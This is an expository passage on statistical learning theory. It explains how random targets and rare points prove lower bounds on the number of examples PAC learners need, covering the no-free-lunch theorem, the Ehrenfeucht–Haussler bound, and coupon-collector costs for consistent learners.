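# How randomly chosen targets and rare examples prove lower bounds on the data needed for learning

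## What a lower bound on examples claims, and the probability it uses

Statistical learning theory studies how well an algorithm can infer a general rule from a limited number of examples. A spam filter, for instance, must use emails that people have marked as spam or not spam to learn to classify new ones. To find out how many examples such a task needs, theorists prove upper and lower bounds. They prove an upper bound by showing that n examples are enough for one particular algorithm, and a lower bound by showing that every algorithm fails with fewer than some number of examples. Lower bounds are hard to prove directly because they must cover algorithms that nobody has written yet. The standard method is to pick the true rule at random and calculate the best average performance any algorithm could achieve.

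### The PAC model and VC dimension

The usual setting is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It has a domain X of points and a concept class C, which is a set of rules that each give every point the label 0 or 1. One rule c in C is the target concept, the true rule, and the learner has no access to it except through examples. The learner receives n points that come independently from some unknown probability distribution D on X, and each point carries the label that c gives it. From this sample the learner outputs a rule h, its hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh point from D. A PAC learner for C must satisfy, for every target c in C and every distribution D,

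Pr[error(h) > ε] ≤ δ.

The failure probability δ allows for unrepresentative random samples, such as one that repeats a single point. The accuracy ε allows for errors on details of the target too fine for the sample to show. The sample complexity of C is the smallest n at which some learner meets the requirement. This is the realizable version of the model, where the labels come from a concept in C. The agnostic version drops that assumption and compares the learner's error with that of the best concept in C.

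Suppose that a seed germinates exactly when the temperature lies in some unknown interval, and that a learner receives the results of n trials at random temperatures. A simple learner outputs the shortest interval that contains every temperature at which a seed germinated. This interval lies inside the true one, so the only errors are near the two ends. Mark off a strip of probability ε/2 at each end of the true interval. (If the whole interval has probability below ε, the error is below ε anyway.) If the sample has a point in each strip, the error is at most ε. All n draws miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn/2), so the chance of missing at least one strip is at most 2e^(−εn/2). This bound falls to δ when n reaches (2/ε) ln(2/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, 148 trials are enough, however the temperatures are distributed.

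How hard a class is to learn depends on how freely it can label a few points. The number of concepts in the class doesn't determine this, since there are infinitely many intervals and they can still be learned. A class shatters a set of points if every labelling of the set agrees with some concept in the class, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals shatter the pair 10° and 20° because some interval contains both temperatures, some contains neither, some contains only 10°, and some contains only 20°. They shatter no set of three, because an interval that contains the lowest and highest temperatures must also contain the middle one, so d = 2.

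In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that, apart from trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class has a PAC learner if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. In that case, a sample of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) is enough. Lower bounds show how much of that sample size every learner needs.

### The order of the quantifiers

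The PAC requirement has the form "there is a learner that succeeds for every target and every distribution". Its denial, which is what a lower bound establishes, has the form "for every learner there are a target and a distribution on which that learner fails". In symbols, with A for the learner and S for its sample of n examples, the bound is

for every A there exist c and D with Pr[error(A(S)) > ε] > δ.

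The hard target must be allowed to depend on the learner, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs c is perfect on c. The hard distribution may also change with n. Sutherland (2025) points out in the lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that a given learner need not keep failing on any single distribution as n grows. A uniform guarantee fails if, for each n, some distribution is still too hard.

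"Every learner" is meant literally. Blumer and colleagues define a learner as a function from samples to hypotheses, and they do not limit its running time or even require it to be computable. A lower bound on examples therefore applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, because more calculation on the same sample does not supply the information they lack.

Sutherland discusses a recent limit on computing time by van Rooij and others, which is a separate matter from the number of examples. Roughly, if some polynomial-time learner did even slightly better than guessing on every realizable distribution for a certain rich class, then fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in the complexity class NP, which most complexity theorists think impossible. This limit applies only to fast learners and rests on an unproved assumption, which the bounds on examples don't need.

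### The no-free-lunch theorem

The simplest lower bound of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the uniform distribution over a domain of 2n points, and let C contain all 2²ⁿ labellings of the domain. A fair coin toss decides the target's label for each point. The learner receives n examples, so at least half of the domain does not appear in its sample.

Now look at one of the points that did not appear. The hypothesis h gives it some label, and h depends on the sample and on nothing else. The coin for this point is independent of the sample, so h is wrong there with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the learner does. Since the points outside the sample carry at least half of the probability, the error, averaged over samples and over targets, is at least

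1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The figure slightly favors the learner because random draws can repeat points. With 20 points and 10 examples, a given point is missing from the sample with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, so the average error is at least about 0.30.

So far the result concerns an average over targets, but a lower bound needs one fixed target. If the expected error, averaged over all the labellings, is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling has expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the hard target for this learner. This is the probabilistic method, which mathematicians often credit to Paul Erdős. It proves that an object with some property exists by drawing an object at random and showing that it has the property on average or with positive probability. With 20 points there are about a million labellings, and the proof guarantees that at least one is hard but does not identify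 which.

The PAC requirement limits the probability of a large error, so we need to turn the bound on the mean error into a bound on that probability. For the hard target, the learner's accuracy, 1 − error, is never negative and has mean at most 3/4. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t), the accuracy is 7/8 or more with probability at most (3/4)/(7/8) = 6/7. So the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and no learner can meet the PAC requirement with n examples for ε = 1/8 and any δ below 1/7.

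The same argument works whenever C shatters a set of 2n points, even if C doesn't contain every labelling of the whole domain. D can put all its probability on that set, and the targets can come from C. So n examples are too few whenever n ≤ d/2, where d is the VC dimension of C, and a class with infinite VC dimension has no PAC learner. Hirata (2025) formalised the textbook version of the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, so a computer has checked the argument.

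Blumer and colleagues keep the sample size free in the same calculation. On a shattered set of d equally likely points, the average error is at least (d − n)/(2d). A learner that satisfies the PAC requirement has average error at most ε(1 − δ) + δ, since its error is at most ε except with probability δ, when it is at most 1. Putting these together gives

n ≥ d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 0.8d. The bound grows with d and also holds for learners that output hypotheses outside C, but it barely changes as ε shrinks. For intervals, it requires only two examples, while the simple learner uses 148. Spreading the probability unevenly gives the missing factor of 1/ε, as Ehrenfeucht and others did in a 1989 lower bound.

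### Why a randomised learner cannot escape

A learner that always predicts 0 for points outside its sample does worst on the target that labels everything 1. In the example with 20 points and 10 examples, its expected error on that target is 0.60. A learner that instead tosses a fair coin for each of those points has an expected error of 0.30 on every target, so randomising halves the worst-case expected error.

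A randomised learner cannot avoid this bound. It is a random choice among deterministic learners, one for each outcome of its coin flips. Each deterministic learner has error at least 1/4 on average over random targets (0.30 in the example), so the randomised learner does too. Some fixed target, which does not depend on the coin flips, must therefore give it expected error at least 1/4.

This is an instance of Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao put forward in 1977 in the study of randomised algorithms. Let μ be any probability distribution over targets and R any randomised learner. Then

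max over c of E[error of R on c] ≥ min over deterministic A of E[error of A on a random c from μ].

The left side is at least the average over μ, because a maximum is never below an average. That average is a mixture of the errors of deterministic learners, so it is at least the smallest of them. A lower bound proved for all deterministic learners under one convenient distribution over targets therefore also holds for randomised learners.

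### Whether the random labels describe the world

The same coin tosses are behind a better-known and more disputed result, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. When one averages uniformly over all possible learning problems, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on points outside its sample. Wolpert summarized this as "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

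Early critics replied that the uniform average assumes the conclusion. If all labellings are equally likely, past examples carry no information about new ones, so learning is impossible and algorithms naturally do not differ. Wolpert answered that any other weighting could favour one algorithm as easily as its rival, so whoever uses an algorithm must justify the weighting that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert also assumes a distribution over learning problems, and has given no good reason for the uniform one or any other.

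Their objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the lower bound. The PAC argument uses the uniform draw only to find a target, and its conclusion doesn't depend on how that target was found. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this weaker conclusion: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This involves no claim about how often such problems arise, so the bound has limited force in a particular application. Sutherland warns that results of this type are extremely worst-case and may reveal little about the problems people actually meet. A learner with fewer than d/2 examples has no guarantee over the whole class, but it may still do very well on its actual target.

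### Counting what a sample contains

Sharper lower bounds use the same averaging step but replace the count "n draws contain at most n different points" with more precise counts, which rely on a few standard facts about random draws.

The Chernoff bound limits how far a count of independent yes-or-no events strays from its mean. If X is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p, then for 0 < γ ≤ 1

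Pr[X ≥ (1 + γ)np] ≤ exp(−γ²np/3).

If a region of the domain has probability 0.01 and the sample has 1,000 points, the region contains 10 sample points on average, and the chance that it contains 20 or more is at most e^(−10/3), about 0.036. A similar bound, with 2 in place of 3 in the exponent's denominator, covers counts that are at most 1 − γ times the mean. Sutherland states the upper version for every γ > 0, but it can fail when γ > 1. With a single trial and p = 0.01, one success is 100 times the mean, so γ = 99, and the formula gives a bound below 10⁻¹⁴ for an event of probability 0.01.

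The coupon-collector fact concerns the time it takes to see everything. When each draw is equally likely to be any of k items, the expected number of draws until all k have appeared is

k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

or roughly k ln k for large k. For 100 items it is about 519 draws, more than five times the number of items, because the last few take so long to turn up.

The missing mass is the total probability of the points that did not appear in the sample. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, write it as

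Uₙ = P(S \ {X₁, …, Xₙ}),

where here S is the set of all points and X₁ to Xₙ are the draws. Their examples are fish in a pond and words in a body of text, where a sample of any reasonable size leaves some species or words out. Its expected value is the sum, over all points x, of p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ, where p(x) is the probability of x. In the domain of 20 equally likely points, after 10 draws, that is the 0.60 computed earlier.

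With this definition, the no-free-lunch calculation extends to any distribution on a shattered set. If fair coin flips decide the labels, every learner's average error is at least half the expected missing mass. The uniform distribution is a poor choice when ε is small, because a learner that needs low error must then see nearly all of the points, which never takes many more than d ln d examples.

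## A random target on rare points: the basic proof

Proving a lower bound that grows like 1/ε requires an uneven distribution where most examples are uninformative, so a learner must draw many examples to get the few informative ones.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, built such a distribution in 1989. They proved that if a class has VC dimension d ≥ 2, and if ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, then every PAC learner needs at least

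(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. The earlier lower bound of Blumer and colleagues had separate terms, one proportional to d and another to 1/ε. Here the two multiply.

### The distribution and the random target

Take a set of d points that the class C shatters. One of them, x₀, is the anchor point, and the other r = d − 1 are the rare points x₁, …, xᵣ. The distribution is

P(x₀) = 1 − 8ε, and P(xᵢ) = 8ε/r for each rare point,

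and the rest of the domain has probability zero. Every possible target gives the anchor the label 1. A fair coin decides the label of each rare point, which makes 2ʳ equally likely targets. Because C shatters the set, each of these targets agrees with a concept in C on every point that can occur, so the problem is realizable.

We can assume that the learner always labels the anchor x₀ correctly. Every possible target gives x₀ the label 1, so changing a hypothesis's label there from 0 to 1 can only lower its error. A lower bound for the corrected learner therefore also holds for the original one. The error is then 8ε/r times the number of rare points that the hypothesis gets wrong, so it is at most 8ε.

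### Average error when the sample shows at most half the rare points

Call a sample poor if at most r/2 different rare points appear in it. Fix the points of one poor sample and leave the target random. At least r/2 rare points are missing from this sample and, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, the hypothesis is wrong on each of them with probability 1/2. The expected number of mistakes is at least r/4, so the average error over targets is at least

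(r/4) × (8ε/r) = 2ε.

We now need a single target that is bad on average over poor samples, because the PAC requirement fixes the target before the sample is drawn. Whether a sample is poor depends only on which points were drawn, not on their labels, so the coins are still fair when we restrict attention to poor samples. The average error over random targets and random poor samples is therefore at least 2ε, so some target c₀ must have average error at least 2ε over poor samples. By Yao's principle, the same holds for a randomised learner.

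### From average error to the chance of failure

Let p be the probability, over poor samples, that the learner's error on c₀ exceeds ε. When the error exceeds ε it is still at most 8ε, and otherwise it is at most ε. So

2ε ≤ 8ε × p + ε × (1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 1/7. (Ehrenfeucht and colleagues state this as a strict inequality, but the rest of the proof doesn't need it.)

The cap of 8ε is essential to this step. If the error could be as large as 1, a learner could have an average error of 2ε while being accurate on nearly all samples and useless on a few. The same calculation would then give only p ≥ ε/(1 − ε), about 0.01 when ε = 0.01. So the anchor point both uses up most of the draws and keeps the learner's rare-point errors from being concentrated in a few very bad samples.

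### How often a sample is poor

It remains to show that samples of size n = r/(32ε) are often poor. Each draw is a rare point with probability 8ε, so the expected number of rare draws is 8εn = r/4. A sample that is not poor has more than r/2 different rare points in it, so it has more than r/2 rare draws, which is over twice the expected number. By the Chernoff bound with γ = 1, this happens with probability at most

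e^(−(r/4)/3) = e^(−r/12).

Putting the pieces together, the learner's error on c₀ exceeds ε with probability at least

(1/7) × (1 − e^(−r/12)).

This is smallest at r = 1, where it is about 0.0114. That exceeds 1/100, so no learner with n examples can meet the PAC requirement for any δ up to 1/100. The same holds for fewer examples, since a learner with n examples could ignore some of them. The restriction on δ is there only to cover very small classes. With 25 rare points the failure probability is at least 0.125, and this lower bound approaches 1/7 as r grows.

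Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients a drug will help. Of its patients, 92% have a common illness that the drug is known to cure. Each of the others has one of 100 rare illnesses, all equally likely. The drug either always works for a given rare illness or never does, but nobody knows which, and learning the answer for one illness gives no information about the others. This is the construction with d = 101 and ε = 0.01, and the theorem applies to a clinic with the records of 312 patients.

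About 25 of those patients have a rare illness. The clinic would need more than 50 such patients to see more than half of the rare illnesses, and the chance of getting even 50 is at most e^(−8.32), or about 0.00024. So for any method the clinic uses, there is some pattern of drug responses for which the method's error exceeds 1% with probability at least 0.14.

The clinic needs more records than the theorem suggests. On average, only about 22 of the rare illnesses appear among 312 patients. If the clinic guesses at random for the other 78, its expected error is about 3.1%. With this distribution of patients, the average error over random response patterns falls to 1% only when the clinic has about 1,730 records.

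### The choice of 8ε and of one half

Both numbers could be different. If the rare points have total probability cε, a poor sample leaves an average error of at least cε/4, because half of that probability is unseen and half of the guesses there are wrong. The error can't exceed cε, so the argument above gives p ≥ (c/4 − 1)/(c − 1). A sample of r/(4cε) examples contains r/4 rare draws on average, where r is the number of rare points. Several values of c compare as follows.

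| Total probability of the rare points | Average error on poor samples, at least | Chance of error above ε, at least | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4ε | ε | 0 | r/(16ε) |
| 5ε | 1.25ε | 1/16 | r/(20ε) |
| 8ε | 2ε | 1/7 | r/(32ε) |
| 16ε | 4ε | 1/5 | r/(64ε) |

The proof fails if the rare points have total probability 4ε, because a learner that has seen half of them and guesses the rest has an average error of exactly ε, which may be good enough. Raising the total above 4ε makes the learner more likely to fail, but it also finds the rare points sooner, so the bound on n is smaller. The value 8ε is a compromise that gives round numbers.

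One half is a convenient cutoff for similar reasons. It leaves enough unseen points to cause a large error, and when r/4 rare draws are expected, the cutoff of r/2 is twice the mean, which is far enough above it for the Chernoff bound to be useful. A cutoff of one quarter, with total rare probability 4ε, would give the same sample size and, for large d, a slightly higher failure probability of 1/6. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues write that they made no serious attempt to optimise the constants. One loss comes from counting every rare draw, even though a second draw of the same rare point gives the learner no new information.

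### The cost of confidence

The bound (d − 1)/(32ε) does not grow as δ shrinks, but a learner that may fail only once in a million runs needs more data than one that may fail once in a hundred. Blumer and colleagues show how much more with a simpler construction that uses two points. The anchor point a has probability 1 − ε, the rare point b has probability ε, and two concepts in the class agree on a but differ on b.

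The probability that b never appears in n draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since −ln(1 − ε) is less than ε/(1 − ε), this probability is greater than δ whenever

n ≤ ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ).

A deterministic learner that has seen only a always outputs the same hypothesis, which gives b some label. One of the two concepts gives b the other label, and if that concept is the target, the learner has error at least ε with probability greater than δ. (Moving a tiny amount of probability from a to b pushes the error strictly above ε.)

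This argument needs no random target, because a deterministic learner always outputs the same hypothesis after a sample of only a's. A randomised learner can toss a coin for the label of b, which halves its worst-case chance of failing. For such learners, the formula should therefore use 2δ instead of δ, which lowers the bound by about 69 examples at ε = 0.01.

With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 456 examples, more than the 312 that the other construction requires for d = 101. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ raises the number to about 1,368. When the VC dimension is small or the learner must be very reliable, the confidence requirement gives the larger lower bound.

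The two-point construction works for every class except those that Blumer and colleagues call trivial, which contain either a single concept or two concepts that disagree everywhere. In a trivial class, one example is enough to identify the target. A pair of concepts that disagree everywhere has VC dimension 1, so no bound of the form d/ε could hold for all classes with d = 1. This is why the main theorem assumes d ≥ 2.

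Every learner must meet both bounds, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. So for every nontrivial class the sample complexity is at least of order

d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

The two terms add because they measure different things. The d/ε term is the number of examples needed to see enough of the many rare points, and the log(1/δ) term comes from the chance of never seeing one particular point. Consistent learners, which always output a concept that fits all their data, are only known to succeed in general with an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the first term. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some other learner always matches the lower bound, and Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) showed that one does, up to a constant.

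Theorists still use this bound in new proofs. For example, *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) studies learners that must stay accurate when the data distribution shifts. It shows that any such learner is also an ordinary PAC learner at some stricter accuracy, then applies the classical bound at that accuracy.

### A learner that knows the distribution

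The hard distribution depends on ε and the class but not on the learner, and only the target is hidden. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) point out in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* that even an algorithm that knows the distribution exactly needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Knowing the exact frequency of all 101 illnesses would not help the clinic in the example, because the frequencies don't show which illnesses respond to the drug.

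This matters in practice because unlabelled data are often easy to collect. A spam filter can learn the distribution of emails very well from millions that nobody has marked. The 1989 proof shows that, in the worst case, that knowledge doesn't reduce the order of the number of marked emails the filter needs. *Relatively Smart* (2026) summarises later research as showing that unlabelled data do not improve the worst-case rate over all distributions, but can help enormously for particular ones.

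Golovnev and colleagues give an example of such help. The points are strings of N bits, and the class has N concepts, where concept i labels each string with its bit i. The VC dimension of the class is log₂ N, rounded down. The target is concept i for a randomly chosen i. Bit i is a fair coin flip, and every other bit is 1 with some small probability η.

A learner that knows the distribution knows which bit is fair. Any two of the other concepts disagree with probability at most 2η, so in effect the learner only has to decide between two rules. With about (12/η) ln(2/δ) labelled examples, its error is at most 4η, however large N is.

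A learner that doesn't know the distribution has to find the right bit. After a few examples, many of the N bits match all the labels by chance, and the learner can't tell them from the target until it has seen on the order of log N examples. So the number of labelled examples needed grows without limit as N grows if the learner doesn't know the distribution, but stays fixed if it does. Golovnev and colleagues also prove that the class of all labellings of a domain has no such gap. Two classes with the same VC dimension, and so the same worst-case bound, can therefore differ in how much unlabelled data help.

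Whether the proof can let the learner know the distribution depends on the model. In Valiant's original version, positive and negative examples come from separate sources, each with its own distribution. Kearns, in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, adapts the proof to this version with two anchor points, one positive and one negative, and obtains a lower bound of (d − 2)/(128ε) for ε ≤ 1/32 and δ ≤ 1/1000. A learner that knew both distributions could determine the labels from them, because the rare points with label 1 belong to the positive source and the other rare points to the negative source.

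### What the bound gives for particular classes

Applying the theorem only requires finding a large shattered set. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did this for several classes of rules over v yes-or-no variables. The simplest class is conjunctions, which require every condition on some list to hold, such as a rule that accepts applicants who have a passport and no criminal record. Consider the v points that each have exactly one variable equal to 0. A conjunction that requires certain variables to be 1 rejects the points where one of those variables is 0 and accepts the rest, so conjunctions shatter the set. The label of each point gives the learner information about only one condition. In the hard distribution, applicants who fail exactly one condition are rare, and the learner needs to see such applicants for at least half of the conditions.

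This gives a lower bound of order v/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ), which Valiant's 1984 algorithm for conjunctions matches up to a constant factor. For a finite class of |C| concepts, any consistent learner succeeds with (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples. There are 3ᵛ conjunctions, since each variable can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or left out. The logarithm of 3ᵛ is proportional to v, so the upper bound has the same form as the lower bound.

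The constant can be large, though. For v = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 11,450 examples, while the lower bounds above give 309 from the VC dimension and 456 from the confidence term.

A kDNF formula accepts a point if at least one of its terms holds, where each term is a conjunction of at most k conditions and the number of terms is unlimited. The points with exactly k ones form a shattered set, because a formula can accept any chosen collection of them and reject the rest. It has one term for each chosen point, requiring that point's k ones, and no other point in the set satisfies that term. With 20 variables and k = 3, the set has 1,140 points, and for fixed k its size grows like vᵏ, where v is the number of variables.

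A symmetric function depends only on how many variables equal 1. A k-decision list is a sequence of rules, checked in order, of the form "if this short term holds, give this answer." A half-space accepts every point on one side of a plane, and a box accepts every point whose coordinates all lie within given ranges. The table below compares the lower bound for each class with the number of examples that efficient algorithms needed at the time of the paper.

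| Class | VC dimension | Excess of the efficient learners known in 1989 over the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of v variables | order v | constant factor |
| Symmetric functions | v + 1 | constant factor |
| kDNF | order vᵏ | constant factor |
| k-decision lists | order vᵏ | at most the smaller of log(1/ε) and log v |
| Half-spaces in v dimensions | v + 1 | at most log(1/ε) |
| Boxes in v dimensions | 2v | at most log(1/ε) |
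| DNF with at most k terms | order v | order vᵏ⁻¹ |

For half-spaces, the efficient learner uses linear programming to find a plane that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The possible extra factor of log(1/ε) comes from the general upper bound for consistent learners, so it might be due to a weakness in the analysis rather than in the algorithm.

The last row, for k-term DNF formulas, is different. These formulas have at most k terms, but each term can be any length. For fixed k, the class has VC dimension only of order v, so the theorem gives a lower bound of order v/ε. The best efficient learner known at the time, due to Pitt and Valiant, output a kCNF formula instead, which requires every clause in a list of short clauses to hold.

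The rewriting works because "(A and B) or (C and D)" is the same rule as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". But kCNF is a much larger class. Its VC dimension is of order vᵏ, so learning it takes on the order of vᵏ/ε examples. For 100 variables and three terms, the two orders of growth differ by a factor of 10,000.

An exhaustive search for a k-term DNF formula that fits the data needs far fewer examples, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial. Pitt and Valiant had also shown that learning k-term DNF with hypotheses of the same form is NP-hard. So the lower bound is essentially correct here for a learner with unlimited computing time, but it was a poor guide to how many examples a practical learner used. It also doesn't prove that an efficient learner needs the extra examples. Such a proof would have to use the limit on computing time, which this argument ignores.

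Kearns gives two reasons for studying the number of examples separately from computing time. A learner needs at least one step to read each example, so a lower bound on examples is also a lower bound on time. And in some applications data are the scarce resource, as in DNA sequencing, where examples were expensive to obtain, and archaeology, where their number is more or less fixed. When the number of examples n is fixed, the bound limits the error ε, so no method can guarantee an error below (d − 1)/(32n) at δ ≤ 1/100.

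### Expected error

For that kind of question, the average error is often easier to interpret than the PAC requirement, and it has a shorter proof. Keep the anchor point and the random labels, and give each of the r rare points some probability q. The average error over random targets is again at least half the expected missing mass, here that of the rare points:

(r/2) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is tiny, little is at stake, and if q is large, the learner sees everything. The expression is largest when q is about 1/n. With q = 1/n, some target has expected error of at least

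((d − 1)/(2en)) × (1 − 1/n)

for every n ≥ d − 1, where e ≈ 2.718. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, credit the result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth.

An archaeologist with 100 classified finds and a hypothesis class of VC dimension 21 cannot guarantee an expected error below 3.6%. For the same data, the PAC bound with constant 32 rules out only guarantees below about 0.6%, which shows how loose its constant is.

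Ehrenfeucht and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on sample size. If n is below (d − 1)/(2eε), every learner has expected error of at least ε for some target and distribution. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,840 examples. In this version, the rare points have a total probability of 2eε, or about 5.4ε.

This bound is close to the best possible. *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1997) compares it with an upper bound of d/n, which a learner designed by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth achieves for every target and distribution. For large d, the upper bound is about 2e, or 5.4, times the lower bound. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) later showed that the best possible bound matches the upper bound up to a factor that tends to 1.

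All these bounds assume that the learner fixes n in advance. Kearns also considers learners that decide when to stop as they draw examples, and he argues that their expected number of examples must be of the same order. His argument multiplies the probability of stopping early by the probability of failing with a small sample. That isn't valid in general, because a learner could stop early only on samples that happen to contain enough information.

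The lower bound still holds for an adaptive learner, with a smaller constant. Suppose every learner with B examples fails with probability at least p on some target. If we stop the adaptive learner after B examples and let it output anything when it hasn't finished, this truncated learner also fails with probability at least p on some target. Runs that finished in time account for at most δ of that probability, so on that target the original learner draws more than B examples with probability at least p − δ. Its expected number of examples is therefore at least (p − δ)B, which is about 0.13B when p is close to 1/7 and δ = 0.01.

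### Better constants

Devroye and Lugosi improve the PAC bound from (d − 1)/(32ε) to

(d − 1)/(12ε),

and their version allows any δ up to 1/20. They use the distribution from the expected-error bound, with probability 1/n on each rare point, and count the unseen rare points directly.

Suppose n ≥ 15 and 12nε ≤ r. Each rare point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1/3, so on average at least r/3 rare points are missing. The number missing lies between 0 and r, so its variance is at most r²/4. The Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, which uses a variable's variance to bound the chance that it falls far below its mean, shows that at least r/6 rare points are missing with probability at least 1/10.

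Since r/6 ≥ 2nε and each point has probability 1/n, the missing points together have probability at least 2ε. The learner's labels for them are no better than coin tosses, so with probability at least 1/2 it gets at least half of them wrong and has error at least ε. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability of at least 1/20.

At the largest n that this argument covers, the rare points have total probability 12ε, compared with 8ε in the 1989 proof. The learner therefore finds them faster, yet the bound on n is larger because the argument allows more rare draws. The 1989 proof establishes only that the sample misses half of the rare points, and it ensures this by keeping the expected number of rare draws down to r/4. Devroye and Lugosi let the expected number rise to r, because the sample then still misses about 37% of the rare points.

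They also derive a confidence term from the same family of distributions by changing the probabilities. For small enough δ it is (1/(8ε)) log(1/δ), which is weaker than the two-point bound of Blumer and colleagues by a factor of nearly 8. Most of their paper deals with the harder case in which no concept fits the labels perfectly and the number of examples needed can grow like 1/ε².

For the clinic, the new constant raises the lower bound from 312 patients to 833. Blumer and colleagues' guarantee for consistent learners requires about 836,000, roughly 1,000 times as many. The constants 8 and 12 in the two formulas account for a factor of about 100 in this gap. The remaining factor of about 10 is the logarithm of 13/ε, the only part of the gap that grows as ε shrinks.

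## How long it takes to see every rare point, and what this costs consistent learners

The extra factor of log(1/ε) in the general guarantee for consistent learners is necessary for some classes. The 1989 proof relies on the sample missing half of the rare points, but a consistent learner that chooses badly can fail when even one is missing. The last few points take far longer to appear than the first half.

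### The coupon-collector lemma

Suppose that each draw is equally likely to be any of k items, and let Z be the number of draws until at most m items are missing. After i − 1 different items have appeared, the next draw is a new one with probability

pᵢ = (k − i + 1)/k.

The wait for the i-th new item therefore has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/pᵢ and variance (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ². Z is the sum of the first k − m waits. Writing Hⱼ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, its mean is

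k/k + k/(k − 1) + … + k/(m + 1) = k(Hₖ − Hₘ).

The waits are independent, so the variance of their total is the sum of k(k − j)/j² over j from m + 1 to k. This is at most k² times the sum of 1/j² over j > m. Since 1/j² is less than 1/(j − 1) − 1/j, that sum is at most 1/m, and the variance is at most k²/m.

Chebyshev's inequality says that a random variable lies at least t away from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t². With t = k√(2/m), that probability is at most 1/2. So if n draws leave at most m items missing with probability at least 1/2, then

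n ≥ k(Hₖ − Hₘ) − k√(2/m) ≥ k(ln(k/m) − 1 − √(2/m)).

The last step uses the bounds ln j ≤ Hⱼ ≤ ln j + 1. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved the lemma in this form because they knew of no textbook version that allows for m missing items.

Seeing all 50 items takes about 225 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 62. The first 40 items take about 79 of those draws and the last 10 take about 146, including 50 for the final item.

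### One missing point is enough

Suppose a factory has 50 machines, at most one of which is faulty. Everything a faulty machine makes is defective, and every other product is sound. Each machine makes 1.1% of the output, and workers make the remaining 45% by hand. An inspector receives a random sample of tested products and must learn to predict which products are defective.

The concept class contains the all-zero rule, which labels every product sound, and 50 single-point rules, which each label one machine faulty. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two machines faulty. Suppose no machine is faulty, so the target is the all-zero rule. An inspector who blames a machine missing from the sample still fits all the data, but has an error of 1.1%. This exceeds ε = 0.01, so the inspector can fail until every machine has appeared in the sample.

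The inspector needs about 225 machine-made products on average to see at least one from each of the 50 machines. Only 55% of products are machine-made, so this takes about 409 products in total. After 409 products, at least one machine is still missing with probability 0.42. The inspector needs 770 products to bring the chance of failure down to δ = 0.01.

If k machines each make a share p of the output, it takes Hₖ/p products on average to see one from every machine, however much of the output is hand-made. Since k can be almost 1/p, and p only has to be slightly larger than ε, this average can be about (1/ε) ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, 90 machines at 1.1% each give an average of 462. For ε = 0.001, 900 machines at 0.11% each give about 6,710, so cutting ε tenfold takes 14.5 times as many products.

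A more careful inspector, who blames a machine only after seeing it produce a defect, fits the data equally well. This inspector makes a serious mistake only if a faulty machine with more than 1% of the output is missing from the sample. The probability of this is below 0.99ⁿ, so 459 products are enough for δ = 0.01, whichever machine is faulty and however the output is distributed. This is close to the two-point lower bound of 456. A sample of 459 products therefore contains enough information, and the careless inspector needs 311 more because of a bad choice among the rules that fit.

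Unlike the earlier lower bounds, this argument fixes the target and shows only that some consistent learner fails on it.

The careless inspector is an extreme case, but one who picks uniformly at random among the rules that fit the data isn't much better. If u machines are missing from the data, u + 1 rules fit, so this inspector blames an innocent machine with probability u/(u + 1). With 409 products the inspector fails with probability about 0.23, and lowering that to δ = 0.01 takes about 707 products.

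### Several missing points at once

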